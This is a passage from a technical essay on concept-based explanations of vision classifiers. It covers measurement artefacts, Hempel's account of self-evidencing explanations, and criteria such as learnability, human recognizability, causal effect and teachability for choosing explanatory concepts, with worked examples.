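The disagreeing pictures, such as bedrooms without a bed and kitchens with one, are only a fifth of the set, but the three detectors' results on them differ clearly.

They can't show where a fault is. A probe that picks up only the class would also score 7% on them, even if the network itself detects the bed first. Determining the order requires changing something inside the network and observing the effect.

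### Gaps that the measurement creates

Label noise, unequal training data, the capacity of the probe and the choice of base rate can each create a measured gap even if the network detects the concept as well as the class.

Suppose a detector is right with probability a, and the labels are wrong with probability e, independently of the detector. Its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a = 0.95 and e = 0.1, this is 86%. An equally good class detector tested on perfect labels would score 95%, so label errors alone would create a gap of 9 percentage points.

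Debole and colleagues think poor labels probably explain why models trained on machine labels get low concept scores. On computer-drawn objects, CLIP's labels for simple colours, sizes and shapes had an average precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30. They suspect this is because the drawings differ too much from CLIP's training images. Labelling mistakes can also hide the gap between concept and prediction accuracy if the mistakes depend on the class, as they do when every bird of a species gets the same list of attributes.

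Class prediction often benefits from training that concept detection didn't get. In their bird experiment, Debole and colleagues found that LaBo predicted the species far less well than the other models. They attribute this to LaBo being the only model without an image network already trained on those birds. When only class prediction benefits from such training, comparing it with concept detection measures the effect of the training as well as the difference in difficulty.

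A probe can create a gap if it has too little capacity, or hide one if it has too much. Researchers test whether an explanation's concepts account for the output by fitting a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the output from the concept values. Excess capacity in the surrogate also distorts these tests.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, compared such tests on an explanation that was perfect by construction and on a random one. One earlier test uses a surrogate with about a million trained parameters, which in one version reproduced the network's top answer 9% of the time from the perfect explanation and 97.6% of the time from the random one. Kumar and Ahuja propose a linear surrogate with no trained parameters, which reached 100% on the perfect explanation. They argue that the surrogate should be simple because it stands for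 the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the output, and an explanation hasn't helped if that reasoning takes a million parameters.

The base rate can change the apparent gap even when the detectors stay the same. For the voting network and its graded concept detectors, average precision is 97% for the class and 88% for a concept if each occurs in half of the pictures. At a base rate of 1/365, these figures fall to 37.5% and 6%. Researchers can correct for this using the existing detector scores, whereas correcting for the other three artefacts usually requires new labels or new training.

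### Explanations supported by what they explain

An explanation can depend on its own conclusion without being circular. Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) calls an explanation self-evidencing if the event it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence for one of its claims. For example, astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the presence of elements in its atmosphere, such as hydrogen and calcium, that absorb light at particular wavelengths. The lines may also be the only evidence that the star contains these elements.

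Hempel gives two reasons why this is acceptable. Someone who asks why the lines occurred already accepts that they did, so the explanation doesn't have to prove it. The explanation also cites the elements and the laws of absorption, not the lines. The lines are only evidence that the elements are present, and that evidence can be strong if established theory implies that the lines occur only when the elements are there.

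The same argument becomes circular if someone uses it to prove that the event happened. Hohwy illustrates this in *The self-evidencing brain* with a footprint in the snow, an example he adapts from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A burglar may be the best explanation of the footprint, and the footprint is then good evidence of a burglar. But if a neighbour suggests that the print is a hoax, we can't cite the burglar to show that it is real, because our belief in the burglar depends on the print being real.

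An explanation of a network's output can be self-evidencing in the acceptable sense. Suppose experiments have shown that a classifier answers "bedroom" only when an internal bed detector responds. A user who sees the answer "bedroom" can infer that the detector responded to this picture and cite that response in the explanation. The answer is the user's only evidence about the detector, but the experiments link the detector's response to the answer, as the theory of absorption links cause and evidence in the star example. Without the experiments, the user has only a correlation between beds and bedrooms, which a class-first network would also produce.

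Hempel's defence concerns how people know that an explanation is true, so it doesn't justify an explanation that reverses cause and effect. Elements in the star cause the dark lines, whatever evidence the astronomer has. In a class-first network, recognizing the bedroom causes the bed score, so explaining the output by that score is like explaining the star's hydrogen by the dark lines.

Shared evidence resembles another of Hempel's examples. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles and are a good basis for predicting the later symptoms. Yet we wouldn't say that a patient developed a fever because of the spots. Hempel suggests that we may be reluctant to say this because we doubt that measles always follows the spots, since a small local dose of the virus might produce them without the full disease. Similarly, a bed can be a good basis for predicting the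 answer "bedroom" even if it doesn't produce that answer. We could test this by putting a bed into a picture of a kitchen, the counterpart of the local dose, and seeing whether the answer changes.

Even a non-circular explanation can fail, because Hempel also requires it to contain information that would have made the event at least reasonably probable in advance. Many rules that language models state fail this requirement. For Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, the stated rule was wrong about 84 items that the model had labelled correctly and right about only 18 that it had labelled incorrectly. Someone relying on the rule would often have expected a different label from the one the model gave.

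People often want an explanation so they can decide whether an output is correct. A doctor who doubts a classifier's answer of "melanoma" may look to the listed criteria for support. Criteria derived from that answer can't support it, because the answer is what the doctor doubts.

In the bedroom example, a vote for "bedroom" has odds of about 13 to 1 of being right. Suppose a sixteenth detector of the same kind, which was not part of the vote, is also positive. If its result was computed from the picture independently of the vote, the odds rise to about 28 to 1, and the probability that the room is a bedroom rises from 93% to 97%. If its result was copied from the vote, the probability stays at 93%, however convincing the extra concept sounds.

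## Criteria for choosing the concepts an explanation may use

An explanation method can use only the concepts in its vocabulary, so researchers have proposed rules for what a vocabulary should contain. These rules concern how well a network detects a concept, whether people recognize it, or whether it affects the output. A concept can satisfy one rule and fail another.

### Concepts that are easier to learn than the class

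Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend "easily learnable" concepts in their abstract. In their discussion, they go further and recommend concepts that are more learnable than the class being explained. To apply this stricter rule, a researcher trains a detector for each concept and keeps the concepts whose normalized average precision is higher than the class's.

This would remove 36 of the 50 concepts in the table of ten scenes. Bathrooms and kitchens would have none left. The art gallery would lose drawing, painting, frame and sculpture and keep only binder, and the indoor store would keep only shanties. A high score for binder shows that a detector can find binders, but not that binders are relevant to art galleries.

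The filter also tends to favour large, common objects, because a small object covers few pixels and a rare one gives the detector few examples to learn from. Normalization corrects for rarity when scoring a detector, but doesn't add training pictures. Other design choices have the same effect. In most of their tests of ELUDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues used only concepts that occur in at least 150 training pictures. When they used a larger vocabulary to explain all 365 scene classes, the penalty that keeps explanations short led to many explanations based on floor and sky.

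A network may use a concept that rarely appears. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "hospital room" whenever it detects a drip stand, even if the rest of the picture looks like a bedroom, and 1% of pictures contain a drip stand. An explanation that omits drip stands could match the classifier's labels on the other 99%, so a test of overall agreement would hardly reveal the omission. But someone investigating a wrong "hospital room" label would need to know about the drip stand.

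### Concepts that people can recognize

A reader who can't find the named concepts in a picture can't check the explanation or use it to predict the network's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well people do this with 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of ten pictures, participants chose which of four scenes the network had predicted.

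Three groups worked with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, respectively. They marked the concepts they saw in each picture, and the interface used these marks to calculate a score for each scene. A fourth group got no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

| Explanation | Median time per picture (seconds) | Concepts recognized (%) | Network's output predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
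| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example pictures | 11.6 | not applicable | 60.0 |

The third column gives the share of a picture's concepts that participants marked. For the concept groups, the last column shows how often those marks gave the network's answer the highest score. Ramaswamy and colleagues had selected only pictures for which correct marks would produce that result, so any shortfall from 100% is due entirely to mistakes in recognizing concepts.

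When predicting the output, participants scored only 4.8 percentage points higher with 8 concepts than with example pictures. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 30 points in these two conditions. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point advantage is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. The 14.9-point drop in recognition between 8 and 32 concepts is a little over twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real.

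In a second task, participants saw how the share of correctly explained predictions rises with the number of concepts, and chose the balance they preferred. Most participants (82%) chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit is based largely on preference, because the recognition results don't show a threshold at 32. Most of the decline in recognition had already happened by 16 concepts.

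The study varied how many concepts people got, so it gives little guidance on which ones to choose. The choice also depends on the reader, since a dermatologist may recognize a blue-white veil that an online worker would miss.

A concept can be obvious to people but irrelevant to the network. In UFO, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that making explanations more understandable made them less faithful.

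### Scores that respond to the right evidence

A concept score should depend on the evidence for that concept. Neither high accuracy nor high selectivity guarantees this. In the occlusion tests on birds, some scores for one body part depended on another part.

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) turns such tests into a general audit. The method alters different regions of a picture, records how much each concept score changes, and fits a second model that predicts these changes from which regions were altered. The "blood vessel" score passes this part of the audit if it depends mainly on regions that contain vessels.

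The audit compared MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, with a vision-language model on photographs of the retina. MedSAM's scores depended more on the correct regions. The vision-language model did better on a separate faithfulness test for vessels, and its scores were more stable under some image artefacts. The results differed between concepts, so a good average score isn't enough to justify using every concept in a vocabulary.

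For MedSAM, the second model explained about 85% of the variation in the concept scores. This measures how predictable the scores are, but scores consistently based on the wrong region could be just as predictable.

The right evidence for a concept isn't always clear. People recognize a bed partly from the room around it, so a score for "bed" that falls when someone covers the surroundings isn't necessarily faulty. A property such as "cluttered" has no region of its own. Even a score based on the right evidence may have no effect on the output.

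### Concepts whose removal changes the output

The causal concept effect that Goyal and colleagues proposed is an average, so large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If removing towels raises the probability of "bathroom" by 0.3 in half the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the average effect is zero.

*CEBaB* (2022) defines an individual effect for text classifiers as the change in output when one concept changes in a particular text and the other factors that produced the text stay the same. *LIBERTy* (2026) compares explanations of single predictions with individual effects, and explanations of general behaviour with average effects. It can calculate these effects because it fully specifies the process that generates its texts, which nobody has done for ordinary photographs.

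Changing one concept at a time can also miss a cause when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a network answers "bathroom" whenever its activations encode either a toilet or both tiles and a mirror. In a picture with all three, erasing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so a test of single concepts would find no cause.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts instead. One kind of explanation is a minimal set that preserves the answer when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. In the example, these sets are {toilet} and {tiles, mirror}. The other kind is a minimal set whose erasure changes the answer, here {toilet, tiles} and {toilet, mirror}. In one of the paper's own examples, the concept "forest" was enough to preserve the answer "deer", which would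 alert a user that the classifier can rely on the background.

With n concepts there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. To make the search manageable, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the answer away from the original class. They report supporting evidence, but the assumption could fail for concepts that count against a class, such as a bed when the class is "bathroom".

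Erasing one concept may also alter others that should stay unchanged. For correctly classified pictures of cars, the same search found an average of 1,602, 167 or 56 sets of concepts per picture whose erasure changed the answer, depending on which of three erasure methods it used. The search had a time limit, so part of the difference may be due to how fast each method runs. Even so, 1,602 explanations of one picture are too many for a reader to use, and Canizales and colleagues favour the ones that recur across many pictures.

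### An explicit remainder

An explanation could also state how much its vocabulary fails to explain. ELUDE, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, does this by approximating the network's class scores as

W·a(x) + V·U·f(x)

The list a(x) records which labelled concepts picture x contains, and W gives their weights. In the second term, the remainder, U condenses the network's own features f(x) into a few unnamed numbers, and V weights those numbers. The method fits W first, then uses the remainder to account for what the concepts don't explain.

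Six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of the answers of a network that tells indoor from outdoor scenes. For a network that sorts scenes into 16 groups, 29 concepts reproduced only 46.2%. A linear classifier that used all the network's features reached 78.0% on the same pictures, so the concepts left a lot unexplained. Adding eight unnamed numbers to the concepts raised agreement to over 75%.

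The 46.2% also combines groups with very different results. The concepts identified 99.0% of the pictures that the network had assigned to homes and hotels, but none of those it had assigned to seven other groups. One likely reason is that the dataset contains far more pictures of homes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to one of Koh and colleagues' bird bottleneck models. From the labelled attributes, ELUDE could reproduce only 29.4% of the model's answers, compared with 26.6% for a standard network. Noise in the crowdworkers' labels probably contributed to this, since the less noisy species lists would have identified nearly every bird.

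The unnamed part of an explanation can be important even if it contains only a few features. Adding eight unnamed features to the bird explanation raised agreement to over 80%. When Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed four, some responded to particular species, so those features were close to the class itself. The researchers warn against citing a small number of unnamed features as proof that a model is sufficiently interpretable.

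Fitting the concepts first also gives them credit for anything correlated with them, so the 95.7% doesn't show that the network uses those six concepts.

### Keeping unreliable concepts and weighting them

Instead of deleting hard concepts, a method can keep them and take their errors into account. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez do this while training a bottleneck model. They penalize the model for depending on concept k in proportion to

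(1 − rₖ) + β·uₖ

where rₖ is the concept's balanced accuracy and uₖ is how much separately trained detectors disagree about the picture. The constant β sets the importance of disagreement. If the detectors agree, a concept with a balanced accuracy of 0.6 has four times the penalty of one with 0.9, but the model can still use it if it helps enough.

On the artificial pictures, this training roughly doubled the accuracy measured after swapping detectors in the setting where concept labels had little influence. Accuracy there had been close to chance, so the improvement left most of the problem unsolved. The method also produces a different model, so it can't explain an existing one.

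FLUENT, which Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, works with existing classifiers. Experts write rules for each class in terms of present and absent concepts. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body. FLUENT then selects the rule that best fits the classifier's answer and the results of separate concept detectors, given how often each of them is wrong. The score of rule r is

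w(r) = P(l̂ | lᵣ) · Σ Π P(ĉᵢ | cᵢ) · P(cᵢ)

Here l̂ is the classifier's answer and lᵣ is the class that the rule belongs to. For each concept i in the rule, ĉᵢ is the detector's result and cᵢ is the true value. The product runs over these concepts, and the sum runs over every combination of true values that satisfies the rule. The rule's confidence is w(r) divided by the total of w over all rules.

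In an invented example, a room is a bathroom if and only if it contains a toilet or a bathtub. Toilets appear in 20% of pictures and bathtubs in 10%. The toilet detector is positive for 90% of pictures with a toilet and 5% of those without. The bathtub detector is weaker, and is positive for 60% of pictures with a bathtub and 10% of those without. The classifier labels 90% of bathrooms and 5% of other rooms as bathrooms.

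For one picture, the classifier answers "bathroom", the toilet detector is positive and the bathtub detector is negative. The possible truths have these weights:

| Toilet | Bathtub | Toilet term | Bathtub term | Product | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.0072 | bathroom |
| present | absent | 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1458 | bathroom |
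| absent | present | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | bathroom |
| absent | absent | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.0324 | other room |

The bathroom rows add up to 0.1546. Multiplying by 0.9 for the classifier's answer gives 0.139. The other rule gets 0.0324 × 0.05, or 0.0016, so the confidence in the bathroom rule is about 99%.

Each detector's measured error rates determine how much weight its result gets. A negative result from the toilet detector multiplies the odds of a toilet by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, while one from the bathtub detector multiplies the odds of a bathtub by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The bathtub concept stays in the explanation, but its less reliable detector has less influence.

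If both detectors are negative and the classifier still answers "bathroom", the bathroom rule has the highest confidence, at 58%. Without the classifier's answer, its confidence would be only 7%. The explanation "it contains a toilet or a bathtub" would then depend mostly on the output it is supposed to explain, so it couldn't reassure someone who doubts that output.

Mirhaji and colleagues use FLUENT to interpret the classifier's answer and the detectors' results in an expert's terms. They do not claim to reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, so FLUENT serves a different purpose from tests of what caused the output.

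Of the 12 pretrained networks tested, the best led to the correct rule 96.7% of the time on artificial pictures with six rules. Two versions of another network both classified over 94% of the pictures correctly, but the version with an average concept accuracy of 93.3% led to the correct rule 93.7% of the time, while the version with an average of 56.9% did so 54.0% of the time. Weighting unreliable detectors therefore can't make up for detectors that carry little information.

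For all 12 networks tested on photographs of bees, the class implied by the chosen rule was correct less often than the classifier's own answer, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. One network's average confidence was 0.967, but its rules were correct only 85.8% of the time. These results may be too favourable, because the pictures used to estimate the detectors' errors included all the test pictures. All pictures of a bee class also had the same concept labels, as in the bird species lists.

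### Adding concepts that people don't have yet

All the criteria so far select from properties that people can already name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machines have concepts people have no words for. Calling a machine's concept "sentiment" can lead readers to assume it matches their own, while a new word would remind them that it may differ.

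One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. For one new word, the training examples contrasted answers that the model Gemma had rated highly with answers it had rated poorly. When asked for answers with a lot of the quality this word described, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite.

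This shows that the word influences the model, but a reader still has to learn what it means. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe the meaning at length in ordinary language, but consider such a description too cumbersome to reuse and combine with other words. They also acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model to describe its new words, then put each description into a prompt in place of the word. Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%. But for a word that made the model overuse "like", the description closed only 32%.

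Gemma also produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. So "lack" passes a test of its effect on the output, but a human reader would learn almost nothing about brevity from it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used teachability as a criterion for choosing concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate the line of play it chose from lines it rejected. They then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept. They kept the concept if this student then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions, and improved more than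 a student trained on random positions.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test, which compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games, removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both. Four chess grandmasters then tried puzzles based on some of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

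| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

Each player attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the percentages correspond to 13 correct out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. Schut and colleagues add that what helps an artificial student may not help a person.

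Teachability has an advantage over learnability as a criterion because it tests whether knowing the concept helps with the task. The concept also doesn't need a name, since the grandmasters learned from examples. But the test measures what a student can do after training, so it doesn't show that the concept caused AlphaZero's moves.

### "Bathroom, because of the toilet"

In Ramaswamy and colleagues' table, toilet scores 39.9 and bathroom 43.3, so the stricter learnability rule would exclude the concept toilet. If each detector found half of its positives, these scores would correspond to about 21 false alarms per 10,000 negatives for toilet and 18 for bathroom. This small difference is a poor reason to reject the explanation.

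Nearly everyone can recognize a toilet, so a reader can check whether the picture contains one. That check doesn't show whether the toilet score depends on the toilet or on white tiles, but researchers could test this with pictures of toilets in showrooms and of bathrooms with the toilet out of view.

Anyone who uses the concept "toilet" to explain why a classifier labels pictures as bathrooms would also have to remove the toilet from those pictures and check whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, they should remove the toilet, shower and tiles together before concluding that the toilet plays no part. If it does, the explanation should still state how much of the bathroom score the named concepts leave unexplained.

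The existing results support only the claim that a direction in the network's activations named "toilet" contributes to the bathroom score. Researchers would need the results of the removal test to say "because of the toilet".
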